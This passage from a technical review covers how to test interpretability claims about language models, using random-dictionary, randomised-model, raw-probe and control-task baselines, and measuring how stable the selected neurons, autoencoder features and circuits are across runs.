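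The best random dictionaries scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained ones, 0.69 on sparse probing against 0.72, and 0.73 on causal editing against 0.72. But the results for the BatchTopK type show that no single random dictionary achieved all three scores.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Sparse probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
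| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder comes close to the trained dictionary on one-feature probing but falls far behind on causal editing. Only the soft-frozen dictionary matches the trained one at editing, and its features can still move far from their random starting directions. A feature that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a new direction at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The best of 73,728 random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with any given target. A soft-frozen feature can therefore move a long way towards a given concept direction, even though Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate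 that it has practically no chance of landing on it. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a new direction, the editing score fell to 0.681.

"Match" is also too strong a word for the results as a whole. Across two models, several layers and three training runs per dictionary, the trained dictionaries did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The editing scores provide little evidence either way at two of the three layers tested, where even the trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would get full credit for leaving other facts alone and none for making the intended change.

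The probing result is the most relevant to detectors. Among 73,728 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the analyst uses the labels to pick the best one. Finding a single feature that separates hallucinated from correct answers fairly well is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary contains a hallucination feature. The analyst has to show that the best feature in a random dictionary of the same size does clearly worse.

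Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Chanin (2026), who helped build the standard set of tests, SAEBench, audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and describes the audit as complementary to the random-dictionary results. He found that two of SAEBench's measures shouldn't be used at all, and that the others vary more between repeated runs and are worse at distinguishing better autoencoders from worse ones than researchers had assumed. These findings also partly defend trained dictionaries, because a noisy test can miss a real advantage. But that doesn't help a provider whose only evidence for a feature is a good score on such a test.

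### A model with random weights

Another way to test the tool is to apply it unchanged to a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the team measured how well each description picked out the words that activated its feature.

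In the larger models, the feature descriptions worked about as well for copies with random weights as for the trained models. They worked no better than chance in a control that replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared, so the test can give a negative result. The random copies passed because their activations still reflected regularities in the text. A random network gives the same word the same starting vector each time, and an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word.

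Features from random copies tended to respond to one word or a few, whereas those from trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers. The scores did not reflect this difference. An early version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title makes a narrower claim about the metrics, which fits the evidence better. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several sparse-autoencoder researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automated method for describing features. Later work by Korznikov and colleagues partly answers that objection, because they used a trained model and found weaknesses in tests that don't use written descriptions.

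The same baseline would help evaluate the medical hallucination detectors. An analyst could run the exam questions through a randomised copy of Meditron and train a detector on the copy's activations to predict the original model's errors. The copy has no medical knowledge, so the detector could succeed only by picking up on the wording of the questions. Ranking the questions by type alone nearly matches Meditron's probe, so this detector might come close too.

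### Raw activations and arbitrary labels

The simplest baseline is an ordinary probe fitted to the raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used this baseline on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had run on a front page. For the probes on autoencoder features, they chose up to 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B.

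For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who chooses the method with the best validation score, without seeing the test results. They compared the practitioner's test scores with and without feature-based probes among the options. With plenty of training data, the practitioner chose a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had expected features to help when examples were scarce or one class was rare, but they found no average gain there either. When some labels were wrong, or the test text differed from the training text, logistic regression on raw activations did better on average than feature-based probes.

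As Chanin notes, a team at Google DeepMind later reported similar results on a safety-related probing task. In the title of its March 2025 report, the team also announced that it was giving sparse-autoencoder research a lower priority. For detection, then, the baseline is a probe on raw activations. If a feature-based detector only equals it, the remaining reason to use the features is that people can read them. Some evidence supports this advantage. In two of three tasks where the test text had changed, keeping only the feature whose description another language model judged most relevant raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 over a probe with eight features, so the description must have carried some information.

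A probe on raw activations needs a check as well, because a flexible probe can memorise its way to a good score. Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed this with control tasks. In a control task, each word receives an arbitrary label, which it keeps wherever it appears. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by learning which word is which. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

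$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Suppose one probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task, and another scores 93% and 60%. The second gives better evidence that the activations represent the property, because the first could have achieved almost all of its real-task score by memorising labels.

Control-task labels, unlike shuffled labels, carry over from the training cases to the test cases because the same words appear in both. For the medical alarm, an analyst could assign each drug name a label by coin toss. A detector design that learns those labels easily could also have learned which drugs the model tends to get wrong, without detecting any sign of an error in progress.

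### Detecting fine-tuning with a random dictionary

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) used a random dictionary to check a detection result. They studied how much supervised fine-tuning (further training on worked examples) changes a model internally. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, for 29 steps on 900 examples of software function calls. They ran 500 passages of ordinary text through the original and fine-tuned models, recorded which features in layer 14 were active together with which features in layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairings.

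The lists from before and after fine-tuning had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.94. On its own that number is hard to interpret, because two fine-tuned models that differ only in their random seed don't have identical lists either. Their overlap was between 0.962 and 0.966, so more than half of the apparent change was no larger than the difference between two runs of the same training. Chen and colleagues therefore used the reruns as their null:

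$$z = \frac{J - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where *J* is the overlap between the original and a fine-tuned model, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the overlap between pairs of reruns. With four reruns, which make six pairs, *z* was −17.8. The original model is much less like the fine-tuned ones than they are like each other.

The six pairs share four runs, so they aren't six independent measurements, and a *z* that large doesn't imply the very small p-value it usually would. Under the null hypothesis, the original model behaves like one more rerun. Chen and colleagues prove that *k* reruns therefore can't give a p-value below 1/(*k* + 1), however large the difference, which is the same limit as for random sets of neurons. With four reruns the minimum is 0.2, and lowering it requires more training runs. The team later carried out 20 reruns, and all 20 differed more from the original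 than any two differed from each other, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048.

For the random-dictionary baseline, the team replaced the trained encoder with 32,768 random directions, kept the 50 or so most active at each position, and rebuilt all the lists. This gave *z* = −16.4, compared with −15.9 for the trained dictionary. Both numbers use reruns of a different training method, reinforcement learning, as the null, so neither is comparable with −17.8. The detection didn't need learned features, which makes sense because random projections roughly preserve the distances between points, so a large change in the activations stays large.

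The control uses a single random dictionary, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between random dictionaries. Chen and colleagues also found that their lists change slightly with the type of graphics processor that builds them. Rebuilding the trained-dictionary lists on one type moved the main result from −19.9 to −17.8, and they haven't repeated that check for the random dictionary. Neither problem seems likely to explain a *z* of −16.4, but testing a few more random dictionaries would be easy and would settle the question.

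Only the trained dictionary provides names for what changed. Among the pairings that fine-tuning removed but reinforcement learning did not, 63% of the lost weight led to one feature, which is active on numbers, blank space and formatting marks. To test the natural explanation that fine-tuning taught the model to pay less attention to boilerplate, Chen and colleagues switched off the features at the other end of those pairings. The effect on the formatting feature was no weaker in the fine-tuned model than in the original. The method had correctly detected that the features were active together less often, but the causal link between them had not weakened, which contradicts the boilerplate explanation.

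### Explanations of insider-threat alerts

Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, audited a case closer to what an assessor might face. An employer wants to catch staff who misuse their access, for example by copying confidential files before they leave. The detector is the language model itself, fine-tuned on the activity logs of ordinary workers. It processes each worker's day as text, and the days it predicts worst become alerts. Sparse-autoencoder features serve to explain those alerts. Most of the logs come from a simulation with scripted incidents.

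The detector worked reasonably well once Angdembay scored only the recorded behaviour. The original score also included how well the model predicted profile fields, such as department and simulated personality. It ranked an insider's incident days above that person's normal days with an AUROC of 0.684, which rose to 0.851 when the profile fields were excluded. The usual evaluation would not have isolated this ability to rank one person's days, because 99.5% of the pairs it compares come from two different people.

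The explanation consisted of five features that were more active on incident days than in a comparison group's records. In a second simulated dataset, changing the comparison group replaced much of the feature list, and the original five features were active on only 14 of 73 held-out incident days, all 14 from two workers.

Angdembay then removed the five features inside the model on 1,362 incident days and 380 matched normal days. On incident days, removal made the model's predictions of behaviour worse by 4.41 thousandths of a nat per token (a nat is a unit of surprise). Removing five other commonly active features as a control had almost no effect, leaving a difference of 4.28. Relative to the same control, removal did more damage on normal days than on incident days, by 4.60 thousandths (95% interval 0.62 to 9.43). The model uses these features to predict behaviour in general, and they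 aren't specific to misuse. The incident-day results and their control could support a claim that the model relies on the named features, but wouldn't show whether those features are specific to misuse.

The audit also checked what each edit did to the model. After removal, some of the five features became active at words where they had been inactive. Random edits of the same size left most of the features' activity in place but amplified it at many words, and edits to the commonly active features affected different positions in the text. Matching edits by size therefore doesn't ensure they are comparable in other ways.

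A stricter control keeps the selected features at their original values and otherwise stays as close as possible to the removal. "Close" requires a rule for how much a change in each coordinate of the model's internal state counts. One standard rule counts all coordinates equally, while another scales each by its typical size. Let θ be the loss under the removal minus the loss under this control. Angdembay calculates how far the rule would have to move before θ disappears, and calls that distance the tipping radius:

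$$r^* = \frac{2\,|\theta|}{\sum_i |c_i|},$$

where *c* measures how fast θ changes as the weight on coordinate *i* changes. If θ is 4 thousandths of a nat and the |*c*| values add up to 80, *r*\* is 0.1. Changing the relative weight of any two coordinates by at most a factor of e^0.1, or about 10%, would then be enough to erase the effect, if the changes all pushed in the worst direction.

In 33 of 34 runs on seven language models, the tipping radius was at most 18% of the distance between the two standard rules. Moving that far removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it. In the main detector, moving about 2% of the distance reversed it. Random changes of the same size altered the effect by at most 11% in most runs, because hundreds of small changes in random directions largely cancel out, so an auditor who tried a few random variations would have declared the result robust.

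This finding is easy to overstate, because the damaging rule requires hundreds of weights chosen with knowledge of the outcome, and nobody would arrive at it by accident. In most runs, switching from one standard rule to the other changed the size of θ but not its sign. The clearest results also come from general-purpose models processing logs and web text, since effects in most purpose-built detectors were too small to measure well. The risk is greatest when the party that designs the control also benefits from its result. Angdembay recommends fixing the rule before computing any outcomes and reporting the tipping radius with the effect, which would make it harder to hide a rule tuned to the outcome.

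### What each baseline can rule out

| Baseline | If it does as well as the trained features | If the trained features do better |
|---|---|---|
| Random feature directions | The score gives no reason to trust these features over arbitrary ones | Training the dictionary helped, but other trained dictionaries may do as well |
| Same tool on a randomised model | The score may reflect the text and not anything the model learned | The features depend on learned weights, though not necessarily on the behaviour |
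| Probe on raw activations | The dictionary adds nothing to detection | The dictionary helps on this task |
| Control task | The probe could have memorised its answers | Memorisation alone doesn't explain the score |
| Edit that preserves the named features | The damage doesn't come from losing those features | The model depends on them, perhaps on every kind of input |

A detector can pass its tests even when the explanation of its features is wrong, because detection requires much less than explanation. Detection requires only that activations differ between cases with and without the behaviour, and that the dictionary keep enough of the difference for a classifier to use. Many dictionaries do this, including some random ones. An explanation also requires features that match distinctions the model makes, respond to the behaviour rather than to the people or topics that happen to accompany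 it, and matter more when the behaviour occurs. Features can fail any of these additional requirements without lowering the AUROC.

If the medical alarm worked as well with a random dictionary as with its trained one, the technical documentation would still need separate evidence for the claim that hallucinations arise from a feature for unfamiliar drug names.

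## How far the selected units change between runs and data splits

Suppose two neurons in a layer respond almost identically, and both are slightly more active when the model is about to hallucinate. A classifier fitted with an L1 penalty will often select only one of them, and which one depends on the cases that happened to be in the training sample.

Since the L1 penalty adds the same cost for every unit of weight, putting a total weight of 2 on one of the pair costs the same as putting 1 on each. Sharing saves nothing, so tiny differences in fit decide the outcome. The algebra is simplest for linear regression on standardised activations (logistic regression behaves similarly but has no such neat formula). Let *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> be the two neurons' correlations with the label, with *r*<sub>A</sub> the larger, ρ their correlation with each other, and λ the strength of the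 penalty. Neuron B gets a weight of zero if

$$r_B - \lambda \le \rho\,(r_A - \lambda).$$

With correlations of 0.31 and 0.30, ρ = 0.97 and λ = 0.1, the left side is 0.200 and the right side 0.204, so B drops out. If the two correlations are swapped in another sample, A drops out instead. Such swaps are common. In a sample of 1,000 cases, the correlations of two equally informative neurons with the label typically differ by about 0.008 by chance, and here a gap of just over 0.006 eliminates the one with the lower correlation.

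An L2 penalty sums the squares of the weights. Putting a weight of 2 on one neuron gives a penalty of 4, while putting 1 on each of two neurons gives a penalty of 2, so the classifier keeps both. As Cavus and colleagues note, Zou and Hastie gave the arbitrary choices of L1 selection as a reason to combine the L1 and L2 penalties in 2005, in what they called the elastic net.

### Measuring overlap, and what chance would give

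In symbols, the Jaccard overlap of two selections *A* and *B* is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two lists of nine neurons that share six have 12 different neurons between them, so *J* is 6/12, or 0.5. Replacing a third of the list therefore halves *J*. Each replacement lowers *J* more when the list is shorter. Changing one neuron in a list of four reduces *J* from 1 to 3/5, or 0.6.

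An analyst can use bootstrap resampling to measure how much a selection depends on its training sample. The analyst draws a new training set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some cases appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. They repeat the whole selection on several such sets and average the Jaccard overlap over all pairs of the resulting selections. Because all the resamples come from the same questions and labels, the bootstrap can't show how the selected units would change with questions from another source.

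An overlap should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of *a* and *b* neurons from a network of *N* share *ab*/*N* neurons on average. For two sets of nine from Gemma-3-4B's 348,160 neurons, the average is 81/348,160, or about 0.0002. The probability of sharing at least one neuron is about the same, so a single shared neuron is "significant" with a p-value of about 0.0002.

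Uniform chance is a very low bar because it assumes that every neuron in the network is equally likely to be picked, including those that are almost always inactive. Suppose instead that the signal is carried by nine groups of 20 interchangeable neurons, and that each run picks one neuron at random from every group. Two runs then share 0.45 neurons on average, nearly 2,000 times as many as under uniform chance, and they share at least one neuron 37% of the time. Any overlap would look highly significant against the uniform null, even though the picked neurons are no different from the others in their groups. For a localization claim, the relevant null is a stricter one that draws substitutes from among each selected neuron's close correlates.

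### Repeating the H-Neurons selection

Cavus and colleagues applied these ideas to the H-Neurons result. They repeated the selection on Gemma-3-4B, one of the six models in the original study, and on MedGemma-4B, a medical model from the same family. For each model, they took 2,000 questions from each of three datasets (TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open) and applied the original ten-out-of-ten filter, using a text-matching rule to judge the answers. They fixed the strength of the L1 penalty in advance, whereas Gao and colleagues had searched for the best value.

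On Gemma, the selection method picked nine neurons for TriviaQA, giving a detector with an AUROC of 0.811, eight for BioASQ (0.974) and four for NQ-Open (0.628). On MedGemma, it picked sets of two to seven neurons, with AUROCs between 0.612 and 0.955. The detection claim therefore replicates very well on biomedical questions but weakly on NQ-Open.

The claim that these results exceed the original gaps on two datasets is unsupported, though. Cavus and colleagues measure the gap from 0.5, the score for always predicting the majority class, while the original gaps were leads in accuracy over random neurons. (They also attribute the original figures, which are for Gemma-3-4B, to a different model family.) They report no random-neuron baseline for detection, so we can't tell whether nine other neurons would have done nearly as well.

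Cavus and colleagues' main contribution is a set of five diagnostic tests for claims that a behaviour is located in a few neurons. Three of the tests examine a single dataset. The table gives the Gemma results and the level at which they would raise a concern.

| Test | Concern if | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected one | more than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
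| Average Jaccard overlap between bootstrap selections | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| L1-selected neurons that also rank at the top under an L2 penalty | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

The TriviaQA column comes from a separate run of the experiment, which selected ten neurons instead of nine.

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 have a highly correlated partner outside the selection. How much this matters depends on the strength of the correlation. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share about half their variance, so one could easily be more useful than the other. At 0.973, the highest correlation Cavus and colleagues found, two neurons are nearly duplicates. The test doesn't establish whether the partners predict hallucinations as well as the selected neurons do. An analyst could check by replacing each selected neuron with its closest partner, refitting the classifier and comparing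 the AUROCs.

If the lists keep their length, two bootstrap selections share on average about 6.4 of ten neurons on TriviaQA, 6.5 of eight on BioASQ, and 2.5 of four on NQ-Open. This overlap is far above chance, but far too low for a second analyst to expect to find the same set again. The averages rest on only five resamples, so the 0.01 by which BioASQ misses the 0.7 level means little. The level is also unfair to short lists, since a list of four falls below it as soon as one neuron changes. Cavus and colleagues describe their thresholds as empirical guidelines, not principled bounds, and call for systematic work to set better ones.

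The disagreement between L1 and L2 partly repeats the first row, so it is less damning than it looks. If 20 correlated neurons split a weight of 2 equally under an L2 penalty, each gets 0.1 and ranks below a lone neuron with a weight of 0.5. Under an L1 penalty, one of the 20 may get the full weight of 2 and rank first. Low overlap is therefore expected given the correlations. It confirms that the ranking depends on the penalty but adds little independent evidence that the selection is arbitrary.

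The diagnostic for transfer between datasets compares the neurons selected on each. TriviaQA and BioASQ share four neurons (a Jaccard overlap of 0.286), TriviaQA and NQ-Open share one (0.077), and BioASQ and NQ-Open share none, so no neuron appears in all three selections. Under a null of uniform random selection, the p-value is about 10⁻¹⁷ for the four shared neurons and about 10⁻⁴ for the single one. Under the toy null with groups of 20 interchangeable neurons, sharing one neuron would be unremarkable, but sharing four would still be rare, at about 6 in 10,000. Smaller groups would make four less surprising. A few of these neurons therefore probably have something particular about them. The best candidate is neuron 4,146 in layer 16, which also appears in MedGemma's BioASQ selection, but nobody has yet tested the effect of switching off that neuron alone.

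The detectors carry over between datasets better than the neuron lists do. The four-neuron NQ-Open detector reaches an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, even though the BioASQ selection contains none of those four neurons. The TriviaQA detector reaches 0.868 on BioASQ. In the other direction, the BioASQ detector falls to 0.626 on TriviaQA and 0.646 on NQ-Open. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hallucinated answers and on correct ones, is about 0.50 on both datasets. The detector still ranks answers slightly better than chance, but classifying them with its threshold is about as accurate as guessing.

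### Suppressing the selected neurons

The remaining diagnostic concerns the intervention claim. Cavus and colleagues multiplied the selected neurons' activations by 0 or 2 and measured the share of 500 held-out questions the model answered correctly, with five random seeds. As a control, they used randomly chosen neurons, with the same number in each layer as the selected set.

| Model and dataset | No change | Selected suppressed | Selected doubled | Random suppressed |
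|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma-4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

On Gemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. Random neurons therefore reproduced more than half of the effect, and the difference was five questions in 500. Cavus and colleagues nevertheless conclude that suppression has a significant effect that random neurons don't reproduce. Their p-values, below 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma, are for suppression compared with no change at all. An intervention claim requires comparing the selected neurons with random ones, and they report no p-value for that comparison.

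The MedGemma result is weaker still. Suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while suppressing the selected ones lowered it by only 0.9. If an arbitrary set of neurons can move the score that far, a fall of 0.9 points isn't unusual. That fall is a net loss of four or five answers in 500, and an exact McNemar's test can't give a p-value below 0.06 for a net loss that small. The p-value of 0.026 therefore probably comes from pooling the five seeds. If those runs reused the same questions, the pooled answers aren't independent and the p-value is too small.

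Even if the effect is real, it doesn't suggest an obvious way to reduce hallucinations. Switching off the "hallucination neurons" made both models answer fewer questions correctly, and so did doubling them. The neurons may have a specific role in hallucination, or changing them may damage the models generally. Cavus and colleagues say they didn't check whether the models also got worse at other tasks, and they call this the most important follow-up. A convincing test would switch off a few hundred random sets of neurons, measure accuracy on the same questions, and report where the selected set ranks among them.

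### Matching autoencoder features across training runs

Neuron 4,146 in layer 16 is the same neuron in every analysis of the same model, but a sparse autoencoder learns its features from scratch each time it is trained. Training starts from random weights set by a seed, and the features come out in an arbitrary order. In one comparison, feature 1,817 of the first run and feature 66 of the second both responded to adverbs such as "often". Measuring stability therefore starts with matching features between runs.

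Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They computed one pairing from the features' encoder directions and another from their decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Chance matches are a concern with correlated neurons, but not here, because two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions have a cosine close to zero.

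By this rule, two autoencoders trained on the same Llama 3 8B activations in the same order shared only 30% of their features, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia-160M. Across nine Pythia runs with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many runs were added.

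Two other papers report much higher figures. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, took dictionaries of three sizes for a Gemini model that turns texts into vectors and retrained each once with a new seed. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained a 15-feature dictionary five times on sentences from a reasoning model's reasoning traces.

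| Study | Source of activations | Features in dictionary | Matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 512 | 91.8% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | ORZ-7B, whole sentences | 15 | 93.3% |

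Most of the variation follows dictionary size, with a smaller percentage of features matching in larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend when they varied only the size, and Venhoff and colleagues cite it to explain their own high figure. But the number of reproducible features can grow even as the percentage falls. In the Gemini dictionaries, 470 features matched at the smallest size, 3,564 at the middle one and 17,856 at the largest. Peng and colleagues argue that a larger dictionary recovers the most common concepts first and then adds rarer ones, which are harder to recover consistently. In support, they found that 72.6% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary they trained.

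Size isn't the only difference between the rows. Peng and colleagues compared decoder directions only, without requiring the encoder to agree, which makes matching easier. Their largest retrained dictionary also used 64 active features per text instead of 32, and Paulo and Belrose found that raising this number lowers the overlap. The type of autoencoder matters too. Those that limit activity with an L1 penalty were more stable than the TopK type in Paulo and Belrose's tests. (The penalty here falls on feature activations, not on a classifier's weights, so this doesn't contradict its bad behaviour with correlated neurons.)

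The 93.3% figure warrants more caution than the others. In an appendix, Venhoff and colleagues report that the feature directions within a single dictionary were nearly parallel, with cosines close to 1 across their configurations. If that was true of the 15-feature dictionary, almost any two features would pass a threshold of 0.7, and a high match rate would be weak evidence that the same features had reappeared. Pairing the features at random and counting the matches would show whether this was the case.

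Changing the training data adds to the variation. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on different collections of text, including one pair that separated Wikipedia-based sources from the rest. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched. They also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, to the same collections. At most 15% of those directions matched, so similar data alone doesn't explain the agreement between the autoencoders.

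The features a dictionary learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well and was about as good at detecting concepts with a single feature. But only 2% of its features strictly matched the reference, a difference that an auditor couldn't detect from the reconstruction and detection scores alone. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Even two dictionaries trained on identical data wouldn't match completely, so the realistic ceiling is below 100%.

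Barez and colleagues recommend reporting feature stability across seeds alongside the reconstruction score, and note that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be the stable ones. But a feature with a clear meaning can still be unstable. One of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries contained a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. A language model given that description could tell with 86.5% accuracy which passages activated the feature. The feature matched to it in the second run responded to single characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. An analyst with only the first dictionary would have had good reason to think the feature was a stable part of the model.

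### Unstable features in a stable subspace

When a feature fails to reappear, the second dictionary may have missed the information, or it may have divided the same information differently. For an example of the second case in three dimensions, suppose one run learns features along the axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another run learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3, which are also perpendicular and of length 1. The cosine between a feature from the first run and one from the second is never higher than 2/3, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet the two sets span the same space, so any direction built from one set can be built from the other.

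In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, changing only the initial weights. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

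The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to word fragments, capitals or punctuation. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even at four unstable features for every stable one to allow for their lower activity. More training reduced their share at first, but it levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

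Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but they occupied a similar region, since the main directions of the unstable features in one run accounted well for those in other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data in 32 dimensions with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly from every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A shared low-dimensional region is therefore enough to cause the instability, although Gerasimov and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove it causes every case in a real model.

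This also explains why more data might never be enough to make dictionaries converge on the same features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two dictionaries trained on different amounts of data do converge if four conditions hold, one of which is that only one set of features, ignoring their order, minimises the training loss. That condition fails if several ways of dividing up a plane reconstruct the activations equally well.

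However, the reproducible region in GPT-2 is large. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the activation space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random direction has around 60% of its squared length inside a subspace with 60% of the dimensions. The claim that a signal lies in this region is therefore true and repeatable, but it rules out much less than a claim that names a feature.

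Checking stability across seeds can still expose a failure that other tests miss. Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights produced features with plausible descriptions, as Heap and colleagues found for other models. But when Gerasimov and colleagues compared several seeds, nearly no stable features remained. A feature that recurs across seeds is therefore better evidence of something the model learned than a feature that is merely easy to describe.

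### Remedies and their costs

Stability selection is a standard statistical method for dealing with unstable lists. The analyst draws many random halves of the training data, repeats the L1 selection on each half, and keeps only the neurons that appear in a large share of the results, such as 80 out of 100. The extra computing is modest. Five repeats would be too few, because a neuron with a true selection rate of 80% would appear in fewer than four of the five results about a quarter of the time.

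The method works poorly when many neurons carry the same signal. If each run picks one of 20 interchangeable neurons at random, each neuron appears in about 5 of the 100 results, and the 80% rule discards all 20. An analyst could easily take the empty list to mean that there is no signal, when it means only that no single neuron is special. One solution is to group correlated neurons first and count how often the runs pick any member of each group, but the analyst then has to decide how strong a correlation puts two neurons in the same group. The elastic net avoids some of this by keeping correlated neurons together, but it produces a longer list.

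For autoencoders, the equivalent remedy is to pool several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features from multiple dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each feature reappeared. They initialized a new dictionary with the 16,384 most reproducible features and trained it briefly. The new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. However, the brief training made some features less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

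Pooling requires training several autoencoders instead of one, and each autoencoder in the GPT-2 study was trained on a billion tokens. Pooling may also remove the features an assessor most needs, because rare features are less likely to be stable. A feature for an unfamiliar drug name would be rare, for example, and its absence from a pooled dictionary wouldn't show that the model didn't represent the name.

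The easiest remedy is to make a less specific claim by reporting a group of neurons or a subspace instead of single units. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) shows one way to test such a claim. Its method explains why a model scores one word above another, such as "bug" above "insect", by listing groups of related vocabulary words. For Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, the researchers took the words that two training runs agreed on and checked how many a third run recovered. It recovered 72–75% of them, compared with 43–49% for a simpler method based on nearest neighbours. Because the test used only words that two runs had already agreed on, these figures overstate the stability of the full groups, which did vary between runs.

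A claim about groups still needs its own baseline, because larger groups overlap more by chance. In a layer of 10,240 neurons, the size of Gemma-3-4B's layers, two random sets of nine neurons share 0.008 neurons on average, while two random sets of 1,000 share about 98. An analyst who reports that two runs found overlapping groups should give the group sizes and the average overlap between random groups of those sizes from the same layers.

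## How far analysts' choices change the reported circuit

Two auditors who examine the same model may use different methods as well as different random seeds and data samples. Each must choose how to search for the relevant units, how to switch off the rest, and how to score what remains. These choices matter especially in circuit discovery, which has many settings and no agreed values for them.

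### How an analyst finds a circuit

Circuit discovery treats a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and blocks of neurons. An edge connects two nodes when the output of the earlier one is part of the input to the later one. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, 12 neuron blocks and 32,491 edges.

Much of the research uses a task called indirect object identification. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The analyst prepares a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names, for which "Mary" is no longer the right answer. To test an edge, the analyst runs the original prompt but replaces that edge's value with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the model's preference for "Mary" hardly changes, the analyst can leave the edge out of the circuit.

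A method called ACDC tests edges in turn and drops those with little effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the edges from gradients, which is faster, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. With either method, the analyst then switches off everything outside the circuit and measures how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, a property called faithfulness.

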